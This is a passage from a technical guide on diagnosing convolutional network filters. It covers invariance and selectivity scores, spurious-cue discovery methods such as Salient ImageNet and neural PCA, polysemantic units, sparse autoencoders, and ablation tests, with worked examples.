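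The threshold also limits how low the score can go. If the higher average is at most 1 and the lower one at least 0.2, δ can't be less than 0.33.

### Variance across conditions and across objects

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, do without a threshold. They arrange a unit's activations in a table with one row per image and one column per transformation, and compute two quantities. The transformation variance, TV, is the variance within each row, averaged over the rows. It measures how much the response changes when the same image is transformed. The sample variance, SV, is the variance within each column, averaged over the columns, and it measures how much the response differs between images. The normalised variance is:

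NV = TV / SV

An NV of 0 means perfect invariance, and an NV above 1 means the transformations affect the unit more than the choice of image does. For a dead unit both variances are zero, so Quiroga and colleagues set NV to 1 as a compromise. If only SV is zero, they set NV to infinity.

With the three vehicles as images and the three views as transformations, A gets 0.03, B gets exactly 1 and C gets infinity. Here are all the scores side by side:

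| Measure | A | B | C | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madan and colleagues, category or viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Madan and colleagues, category only | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |
| Jang and colleagues, threshold 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Jang and colleagues, threshold 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Cooper and colleagues, threshold 0.2 | 0.91 | Excluded | Excluded | 1 |
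| Quiroga and colleagues | 0.03 | 1 | Infinite | 0 |

Normalised variance separates the three filters most clearly, and it gives C the worst score instead of the best. But B scores 1, the same as a dead unit, so a tester who sees a 1 still has to check the grid. The measure also doesn't use labels, so a water detector that looks like a robust boat filter in the grid would score just as well as a real one.

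To check that the measure responds to real differences, Quiroga and colleagues trained networks on increasingly varied rotations, scalings or shifts of the same images. Normalised variance showed the expected increase in invariance, but their version of the Goodfellow score did not, and in many cases it indicated less invariance in networks trained on more transformations. This may be due to their changes to the original measure. Their formula for the local rate averages over all images instead of only those that excite the unit most, and they estimated the threshold from a normal curve to save memory.

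They also tested how much data the measure needs, using a calculation with 2,304 images and 2,304 transformations as the reference. With 24 of each, the result was off by at most 10.6%, and with 385 of each, by at most 1.5%. These errors are for layer averages on small images, so a single filter may well need more data.

### Range or ratio

The measures disagree partly because they express a change differently. A fall in activation from 0.9 to 0.7 has the same range as a fall from 0.3 to 0.1, so Madan and colleagues' formula gives an invariance of 0.8 for both. The ratio used by Jang and colleagues gives 0.88 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The range has an advantage if the filter feeds the class score directly, because that score is a weighted sum and losing 0.2 of activation lowers it by the same amount wherever the fall starts. The ratio is better at picking out a weak filter that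 has lost most of its response.

The range also depends entirely on the two most extreme conditions. Suppose a filter's response is 1 in nine views and 0 in the tenth. Its range is 1, so its invariance is 0. Comparing one of the good views with each of the other nine and averaging the ratios gives 0.89. For a safety check the lower score may be the right one, since a pedestrian detector that fails from one angle is a problem. But testing more views can widen the range and never narrow it, so invariance scores from ten views and from three aren't comparable.

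Cooper and colleagues average over a whole set of conditions before taking the ratio, which also hides failures. Suppose a filter gives 1 in the trained orientations, 1 in half of the new ones and 0 in the other half. Its average for the new orientations is 0.5, so it gets the same δ, 0.67, as a filter that gives 1 in the trained orientations and 0.5 in every new one.

### Which layer, and before or after pooling

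Scores from different layers aren't directly comparable. Madan and colleagues focus on the last convolutional layer, while Jang and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues focus on the penultimate layer. These layers are sensible choices for predicting a network's decisions because little or no processing follows them. Madan's and Jang's groups both found that their scores rose through the network, so a low score in an early layer doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

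Pooling a feature map before scoring it can make a fully variable filter score as fully invariant. Suppose a map has two positions, and the filter gives 1 and 0 for the original image, then 0 and 1 after the object moves across. If the tester averages the map first, the response is 0.5 both times and the invariance is 1. If the tester scores each position and then averages the scores, the invariance is 0, because each position has switched between responding and not responding. Quiroga and colleagues do something close to the second. They compute both variances at every position, average each over the map, and then divide.

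In this example the filter has lost no information, since its map moved with the object. Researchers call this equivariance, meaning that the activations change in a way that follows the change in the image. A score that measures only invariance can't distinguish equivariance from a loss of information. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) propose two separate scores for a whole layer. They also object to averaging the scores of individual units, because this assumes that units work independently, whereas networks spread information over many units.

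Their method treats the positions in the feature maps as variables and the responses of all filters to all images as observations. After discarding minor variation, it finds pairs of spatial patterns, one in the original activations and one in the transformed activations, that are as strongly correlated as possible. The equivariance score is the average correlation of these pairs. The invariance score also requires the two patterns in each pair to be the same, so it falls if the information has moved elsewhere in the map. When Lin and colleagues artificially shifted, scaled or rotated a layer's activations, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance dropped sharply. Random activations scored close to zero on both.

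They then trained ResNet-18 on small photographs and tested it with slight rotations, shifts and changes of size. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. The early layers therefore had low invariance because their responses changed predictably with the image, not because they had lost information about the object.

These scores can't replace a filter-by-filter test because they describe a whole layer and don't identify which of its filters are robust. They also use no category labels, so they can't distinguish a layer that follows the object from one that follows the background. They can't be used after global average pooling, which leaves no spatial map to compare.

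### From filters to a single score for a layer

A filter in one network usually has no exact counterpart in another, even if the two differ only in their random starting weights. Comparisons between networks therefore tend to use a summary of each layer. Quiroga and colleagues trained each of their networks 30 times from different starting weights and found that the scores in each layer varied very little between runs.

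The choice of summary statistic matters most when a layer contains different kinds of filter. For example, if 20 of a layer's 100 filters have an invariance of 0.9 and the other 80 have an invariance of 0.2, the median is 0.2, the mean is 0.34, and the mean of the top 20% is 0.9.

Goodfellow and colleagues use the top 20% of units when comparing depths. They argue that a network might sensibly use some units for an object's identity, others for its position and others for its orientation, and that averaging over all units would lower the score of a network that divides the work this way. Quiroga and colleagues reply that nobody has a method for choosing the percentage, and that different transformations may need different ones.

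Madan and colleagues take the median score, which describes the typical filter and isn't affected by a few extreme ones. But a median of 0.2 could come from the layer described above, with its 20 excellent filters, or from a layer with none. Scoring only the top 20% leaves out the other 80 filters, which also feed the class scores and can outweigh the good ones. Jang and colleagues plot the full distribution of scores, which shows both groups.

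### Filters tuned to mirror-image views

One number is sometimes not enough to describe even a single filter. Here are two more invented filters, D and E, with their average activations for cars in five views. Both give 0.1 for everything else.

| Filter | Left side | Front left | Front | Front right | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

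The two rows contain the same five numbers in a different order, so D and E have the same selectivity (0.71), invariance (0.3) and combined score (0.46). Yet D recognises a car from either side, and E only from the left. If training had included only left-hand views, D would still work on right-hand views and E would not. Pairwise scores separate the filters, but which one scores higher depends on the pair of views. From the left side to the right, D scores 1 and E 0.36, while from the left side to the front, D scores 0.36 and E 0.71.

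Filters like D occur in real networks. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) rendered objects from nine categories in nine views, from one profile to the other. For each layer of AlexNet, they tabulated how different the activations were for every pair of views. They then flipped this table left to right, which swaps each view for its mirror image, and correlated the result with the original table. A high correlation means that the layer distinguishes between views but responds similarly to mirror images.

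For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, this index was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers. It jumped to above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, which combines information from all positions. Cars and boats already had high values in the first convolutional layer, probably because their front and back halves are roughly symmetrical too. The index stayed low throughout for fruit and flowers, which have no clear left and right.

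The jump comes from pooling over positions. In the last convolutional layer, the feature maps for a mirrored image are approximately mirror images of the maps for the original. A filter that detects a nose in profile, for example, may respond on the left for one image and on the right for the other. This difference disappears once the network combines all positions. The index barely changed when Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the fully connected layer with plain averaging over positions.

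Mirror tuning also depends on training. A network trained on photographs of house numbers, where most digits are asymmetrical, had little mirror tuning for faces. Farzmahdi and colleagues then mirrored half of the digits and kept their labels, so that a reversed 7 still counted as a 7. The network trained on these images developed strong mirror tuning for faces it had never seen. When they used the same images but gave the reversed digits separate labels, the tuning stayed weak.

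A low value of this index can mean either that the layer responds differently to mirror images or that it responds equally to all views. For a single filter, the tester can correlate the row of activations with the same row reversed, which gives 1 for D and −0.81 for E. The correlation is undefined for a filter with a perfectly flat row, but the invariance score already identifies such a filter.

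The researchers found mirror tuning because they had thought to compare opposite views. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require guessing what to compare. It searches for images that differ as much as possible from the one that excites a unit most, while preserving the unit's response. The results depend on where in the network the method measures the difference. Maximising the difference between pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while using a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour. Using a deep layer tended to produce new viewpoints or several copies of the object.

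## Finding out which visual cue a filter responds to

Invariance scores don't identify which part of an image causes a filter's response. Changing the background can show that an apparent boat filter responds to water, but only if the tester thinks to try it. In a network with 1,000 classes and 2,048 units in its penultimate layer, the main difficulty is knowing which cue to test.

According to Singla and Feizi, most earlier methods relied on people to list likely cues in advance, so they could miss cues nobody had thought of. Their procedure, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, first picks the units that matter most for a class. People then look at what activates those units.

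### From a unit to a named cue

Singla and Feizi took their units from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In adversarial training, each image is changed slightly to mislead the network as much as possible, and the network is trained to give the right answer anyway. Papers often call such a network robust, but they mean robust to small pixel changes, not that its filters are robust to pose or lighting. These networks are useful here because their units often respond to things people can recognise.

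For each class, the procedure ranks the 2,048 units by importance:

importance of unit j for class c = (mean activation of unit j) × wⱼ(c)

The mean covers the training images that the network assigns to class c, and wⱼ(c) is the unit's weight in the class score. A unit with a mean activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.6 has an importance of 0.3, so it ranks above a unit with a stronger mean activation of 2.0 but a weight of only 0.1, whose importance is 0.2. Singla and Feizi kept the top five units for each class. An earlier method picked the units that best predicted the network's mistakes, but that can miss a spurious cue that leads to correct answers, such as grass in a dataset where every cow stands on it.

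To find out what a unit responds to, the researchers took the five images that activated it most, out of those the network had assigned to the class. Several things may appear in all five, so they overlaid each image with a heatmap of the unit's activation at each position. In one case, the heatmaps showed that the unit responded to the ground rather than the water or the sky.

Heatmaps can also be ambiguous, as when one covered both a cougar and some wires. For such cases, Singla and Feizi also altered the images to raise the unit's activation. A program calculates how each pixel affects the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times. The altered image made it clear that the unit was responding to the wires. In an ordinary network, this optimisation often produces noise that people can't interpret, which is another reason to use an adversarially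 trained one.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each pairing of class and unit. They saw the images, the heatmaps and the altered versions, along with a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. They said whether the unit's cue was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class. The label applies only to the pairing, since a flower detector is spurious for "butterfly" but would be core for "daisy".

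The study covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which gave 1,160 pairings. Workers judged 160 of these spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. Singla and Feizi chose classes on which several networks had done especially well or badly, so the share of affected classes, 40%, isn't an estimate for ImageNet as a whole. They found more spurious units ranked fourth and fifth than ranked higher, so checking beyond the top five would probably reveal more.

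### Adding noise to the cue

Singla and Feizi next tested whether ordinary networks were sensitive to the same cues. For each pairing of a class and a unit, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class. They used the heatmaps as masks to add a small amount of noise where the unit responded strongly and almost none elsewhere. They chose noise over blacking out the region because the networks had not been trained on images with black patches, so the patches themselves might have lowered accuracy.

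These are the losses for an ordinary ResNet-50, at a noise level low enough to preserve the images' content. With 65 images per pairing, each image accounts for 1.54 percentage points.

| Class | Spurious cue | Loss of accuracy (points) | Fewer images correct, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Keys | 46.15 | 30 |
| Band aid | Fingers | 41.54 | 27 |
| Plate | Food | 32.31 | 21 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 21.54 | 14 |
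| Potter's wheel | Vase | 21.54 | 14 |

These losses are hard to interpret without knowing how much the network loses when the same noise covers the object itself. For the class "drake", a male duck, the network lost at least 41.5 points when the noise covered a spurious cue such as the water, and at most 4.6 points when it covered a core feature such as the head. In 34 of the 93 classes, the network lost at least 20 points more when the noise covered one of the spurious cues than when it covered one of the core features.

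Averaged over the classes, though, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core features as from noise on spurious cues. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. The result could also mean that noise reduces accuracy almost anywhere in the picture. The masks are also inexact, so noise meant for the fingers may also fall on the plaster.

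The noise test is also limited to images in which the object is present, so it can't show whether fingers alone would make the network predict "band aid".

### Finding cues that several units share

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) looked for cues that are enough on their own to produce the wrong answer. Like Singla and Feizi, they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and multiplied each unit's activation by its class weight to get its contribution to the class score. But they examined how these contributions vary between images of a class, rather than averaging them over the class as Singla and Feizi did.

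Their method, neural PCA, uses principal component analysis to find patterns in this variation. Each pattern, or component, is a direction v, a list with one number per unit. Its contribution to the class score of an image is:

α = (sum of the numbers in v) × (projection onto v of the image's difference from the class average)

Suppose a class depends on two units, each contributes 2 on average, and v is (0.8, 0.6). In one image, the units contribute 4 and 3.5, which is 2 and 1.5 above average. The projection is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.5, and the numbers in v add up to 1.4, so α is 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5. Together the two units raise the score by 3.5, and the component accounts for all of it.

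For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most. For each component, they started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels over 200 steps to raise the component's α, with a limit on the total change. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If one of these images shows a bird feeder but no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone may be enough to trigger that label.

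A machine-learning researcher then inspected the ten components. A component counted as spurious if its generated image mainly showed something outside the class, its five top training images all showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person reviewed only those 337 and confirmed 322, in 230 classes. This check could remove false alarms but could not find cues the researcher had missed.

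The earlier study missed cues including bird feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus for "koala" and labels for "hard disc". Averaging across images may be part of the reason. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. A unit that outputs 2.0 in 15% of images and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.3. It would rank below a unit with the same weight that outputs 0.4 in every image, even though it can have a much larger effect when a feeder is present.

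To check the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs from the web that showed the cue without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds. Some of these pictures showed bees on the feeder, and "bee" is an ImageNet class, so a correct label was available. This is stronger evidence of a harmful cue than the noise test provides, because the photographs were unedited and contained no hummingbird. But the team used the components to search for suitable photographs, so the result doesn't show how often the mistake happens.

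OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports a similar mistake. An activation atlas shows what many units respond to jointly, and one atlas suggested that a network used noodles to tell woks from frying pans. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the network 45% of the time.

### What top images and heatmaps miss

The images that activate a filter most may not show everything it responds to. Suppose a filter activates at 1.0 for fingers and 0.6 for a plaster on any surface. Its top five images will all show fingers, so people will call it a finger detector, but it would also help the network recognise a plaster on a table. Singla and Feizi checked that their labels held beyond the top five. Workers compared the five strongest and five weakest of the 65 images for each spurious pairing, and in 152 of 160 cases most of them saw the same cue in both groups. But even the weakest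 five are in the top 5% of their class by activation.

How much weaker responses matter seems to depend on the network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step of a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But in the CNNs that Jang and colleagues tested, weaker responses mattered for accuracy. A single neuron's strong and weak responses can also have different meanings. Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, linked concepts in language models to particular ranges of a neuron's activation. Changing only the relevant range damaged other concepts much less than masking the whole neuron.

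A tester can guard against this by also looking at images that produce weaker responses, such as those around the 90th percentile and the median. Searching for very different images that produce the same response, as described in the previous section, can also help.

Heatmaps work only for cues that have a location. Singla and Feizi note that their method might not find signals such as a person's gender or race, which can't be shown by highlighting a region. The same is true of the colour of the light. A filter that responds to evening light may produce a heatmap that covers the whole picture, or one that is brightest on the bonnet of a car, where the light reflects. A viewer could easily mistake this filter for a bonnet detector. Comparing its responses to photographs of the same car under different lights would reveal the mistake.

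Another weakness is that the units come from an adversarially trained network, while the network in use is usually an ordinary one. The cues carry over to some extent, since ordinary networks lost accuracy in the noise test and made mistakes on the web photographs. But both tests began with cues from adversarially trained networks, so they couldn't reveal a cue that only ordinary networks use. They also don't show which filter in an ordinary network detects fingers, because the units of two networks don't correspond one to one. Someone diagnosing a particular network should therefore rank its own units and collect their top images, and treat the published cues as candidates to check.

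Filter names can also mislead. Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'* describes the same problem in neuroscience. Binxu Wang, a researcher there, warns that calling a brain cell a "cat neuron" can be misleading, because researchers choose the test pictures and may leave out the patterns that excite the cell most.

### Filters that seem to respond to several things

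The best-known polysemantic filter, meaning one that responds to several unrelated features, is an InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than it has units stores each feature as a combination of units, so each unit helps represent several unrelated features.

Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. Cammarata helped present the cat-and-car unit as an example in 2020, and now describes it as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In the essay, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's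 *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

If that is right, some apparently mixed filters are condition detectors, like the invented filter C. In a grid of vehicles, a V-shape detector could look like a car filter that works only from certain angles. Adding cats to the grid would make it look polysemantic. Drawings of V shapes in different sizes and orientations, together with round-faced cats, would test Cammarata's explanation more directly. A strong response to the round-faced cats would mean that the filter responds to something besides the V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

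Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the units were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The new network remained largely interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes, and smaller versions had units for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car. An older CNN is therefore likely to have more confusing filters than a newer design.

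The percentages depend on what counts as a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines this too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The risk of too loose a definition is clearest with abstract themes. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a unit in CLIP, a system trained on images and text, that responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. All three fit one theme, but a tester still needs to know that the written word alone can activate the unit.

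Much of the other recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs on different occasions. For example, one neuron in their study adds the name "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

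Shone and Dunlap's approach looks at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. This is easy to apply to the penultimate layer of a CNN, where the class weights give each unit's contribution directly. A unit that responds to both cats and cars may have a large weight for "sports car" and almost none for any breed of cat. The unit then mainly helps the network identify cars, though cats could still activate it and lead the network to answer "sports car" wrongly.

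Some units have more than one role. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in their language model had a single or dominant role, but that some were genuinely polysemantic. They separated a neuron's roles by grouping its activations according to which other neurons were involved. A similar approach works for ResNets. If one set of earlier filters drives a unit's response to cats and another drives its response to cars, a tester can score the two responses separately.

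### Filters or learned directions

If a feature really is spread over several units, scoring the units one at a time will miss it. Suppose two units give the following activations:

| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to cats and cars, and unit 2 to cars and boats. Their combined activations (0.7, 0.7) identify a car, although neither unit does so alone.

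A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to find such combinations. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. Each number controls how much of one learned direction goes into the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the numbers. In the example, the autoencoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from 0.7 of the cat direction and 0.7 of the boat direction, with a penalty of 1.4. Using the car direction alone gives a penalty of only 1, so training favours a separate direction for cars. However, the autoencoder would then also indicate a car if a faint cat and a faint boat appeared together.

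*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of a CNN. Earlier researchers had found units that detect curves at various angles, but none for some angles. The autoencoders found directions that detect curves at the missing angles, and they also split some mixed units into simpler parts. Early layers can therefore contain useful detectors that a search of single filters would miss.

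Evidence from language models is more favourable to individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. But *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neither result settles the question for CNNs, whose filters have a different structure and apply the same pattern at every position.

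Individual filters are a better place to start diagnosing a CNN than the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. The network already uses its filters, and each one's contribution to a class can be read from the final weights. A sparse autoencoder is another model to train, and it introduces its own errors. Common summary scores often can't establish whether its directions reflect anything the original network learned, but a second autoencoder trained on a copy of the network with random weights provides a comparison. Directions are worth the extra work if no filter seems to account for a known failure, or if a filter's top images have nothing obvious in common. For the penultimate layer, neural PCA takes less work, and its components are also directions that combine several units.

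Even a single direction may be too narrow to represent an object that changes pose. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a vision model that represents a rabbit with a small group of directions, which also represent its ears and face. For a walking wolf, the activations within such a group shift as the animal moves.

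The two-unit table shows why this matters for scoring. Suppose its three rows showed a rabbit facing left, forwards and right, instead of three different objects. Each unit's response would range from 0 to 1, so both would have an invariance of 0, and an autoencoder might learn a separate direction for each view. But the combined strength of the two units (the square root of the sum of their squared responses) would be about 1 in every view, so as a pair they would score as a robust rabbit detector.

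## Testing whether the network's decisions depend on the filter

A filter that responds to water does no harm if it does not affect the class scores. After identifying the cue behind a filter's response, a tester therefore still has to check whether the network's predictions depend on that filter. For a unit in the penultimate layer, the weights connecting it to the class scores largely show this. Filters in earlier layers do not connect directly to the class scores, so the tester has to change a filter's output and see which predictions change.

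### Four tests on a small network

Suppose a network sorts pictures into boats and cars using four units in its penultimate layer. (The network and all its numbers are invented.) The hull unit gives 1 for every boat and 0 for every car, and the wheel unit does the reverse. The water unit gives 1 when the picture contains water and 0 when it doesn't. The sky unit gives 2 for every picture. The training set has as many boats as cars, with 95% of the boats on water and 95% of the cars on dry land. The network answers "boat" when the boat score is higher than the car score, so its decision depends on the difference between them, the margin:

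margin = hull − wheel + 3 × water + 0 × sky − 1.5

The simplest test is to read the weights. Each weight in this formula is the unit's weight for "boat" minus its weight for "car". The subtraction matters because a unit with a weight of 3 for both classes would raise both scores equally and never change the answer. The sky unit has a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the choice between "boat" and "car". The water unit has the largest weight, so it is worth examining further.

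Singla and Feizi ranked units by multiplying each unit's weight by its mean activation, which gives the unit's typical contribution. On the training boats this is 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 for the water unit and 1 for the hull unit. The product can overstate the importance of a unit whose output hardly varies. If the sky unit had a weight of 1, its product would be 2, but it would add the same 2 to every picture's score and so wouldn't help distinguish boats from cars.

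In an ablation test, the tester fixes the unit's output so that it no longer depends on the picture, then runs the images again. The usual choices are zero and the unit's mean over the training set, which for the water unit is 0.5. The tester should compare the effect on pictures where the cue and the label agree with the effect on pictures where they conflict. A positive margin means "boat":

| Picture | Cue and label | Intact network | Water unit fixed at 0 | Water unit fixed at 0.5 |
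|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | Agree | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Car on land | Agree | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Boat on land | Conflict | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Car by water | Conflict | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |

The intact network is right whenever the cue and the label agree and wrong whenever they conflict, so it would score 95% on a validation set that resembles the training set. With the water unit fixed at its mean, it gets all four pictures right. With the unit set to zero, it calls every picture a car, because the unit's average contribution of 1.5 no longer offsets the constant of −1.5. Someone who zeroed the unit and tested only boats on water would wrongly conclude that it was essential for recognising boats.

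The margins also distinguish a spurious cue from a core feature. Fixing the water unit at its mean moves the margin 1.5 towards the wrong answer on pictures where the cue and the label agree, and 1.5 towards the right answer where they conflict. Fixing the hull unit at its mean moves the margin 0.5 towards the wrong answer on all four pictures. Accuracy alone wouldn't show the hull unit's effect, since fixing that unit doesn't change any answers.

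Sorting the pictures this way requires labels for the cue. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses a quicker check that needs only class labels. Within one class, it subtracts a unit's median activation on correctly classified images from its median on misclassified ones. To repair the network, it suppresses units with a positive result. In the boat network, the water unit scores 1 − 0 = 1 for cars but 0 − 1 = −1 for boats, so a tester who checked only boats would miss it.

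### Memorisation and single units

Ablating many units in turn can also help to detect memorisation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks on data in which some or all of the labels were random. They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and recorded how fast accuracy on the training images fell. They used training images because no network can predict random labels for new ones. The networks were a small non-convolutional one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

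Networks trained on random labels lost accuracy significantly sooner, although the curves didn't always follow the exact share of random labels. Morcos and colleagues argue that this happens because memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to hold something the network needs.

They found a similar pattern with true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in starting weights, data order and learning rate, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another experiment, with 192 networks, the area under the ablation curve had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

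The test images in these experiments came from the same source as the training images, so a steep ablation curve is a sign of memorisation but little evidence of reliance on spurious cues. A network that detects a spurious cue such as grass with dozens of filters might have a very flat curve. Dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, can also flatten the start of the curve. Morcos and colleagues found that dropout protected memorising networks only until the share of units removed reached about the share switched off in training. They expected this result if such networks store just enough copies of the memorised information to withstand dropout.

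A network can also memorise only the exceptions in its training data. Waterbirds, a standard test of spurious cues, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report these accuracies for a ResNet-50:

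| Group | Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The group sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which lists the sizes in a different order from the groups. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) confirms that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.

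You et al. zeroed the one, two or three filters whose weights most strongly affected the training error for each group. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points in the two large groups but by up to 11.96 points in the small ones, or 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. Test accuracy stayed relatively stable, and they conclude that a few filters had memorised the unusual training images.

That may be part of the explanation. But the network got about half of the landbirds on water wrong even in training, so it hadn't memorised most of them. Many images in that group probably also had margins close to zero, where any disturbance can change the answer.

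### Selective units and damage to single classes

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether class selectivity predicts a unit's importance. They measured selectivity with the same formula as Madan and colleagues, and importance by the rise in test error after ablation. In the digit network the correlation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. The negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

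Average accuracy can hide serious damage, however. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ablated single units in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

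For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of these drops could be chance, because Zhou and colleagues picked the worst of 365 results for each unit. To check this, they also removed random combinations of units. This lowered accuracy on single classes by less, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

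Ablating more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class. Predicting which class that would be was harder. A classifier given a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes predicted the right class for 38% of units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity is therefore informative, but ablation is still needed to find out which class depends on a filter.

Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, since it removes them from a network that has already learned to use them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They minimised

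classification error − α × mean selectivity

so a negative α discouraged selective units and a positive α encouraged them. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. An α of 5 lowered accuracy to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about 2 points when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. The networks had not simply moved their selectivity into combinations of units, because the highest selectivity that any linear combination could recover fell too.

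A low selectivity score alone is therefore no reason to distrust a network. Leavitt and Morcos tested only on images like those in training, so their result doesn't contradict Madan and colleagues' finding that networks with more selective and more invariant units did better on withheld pairings.

The size of a weight is another unreliable guide to its importance. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose removal affected accuracy most. The two sets overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Yet when they removed the largest 10% from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, and 20 rounds of retraining didn't restore it. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band of weights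 around the top 0.1%.

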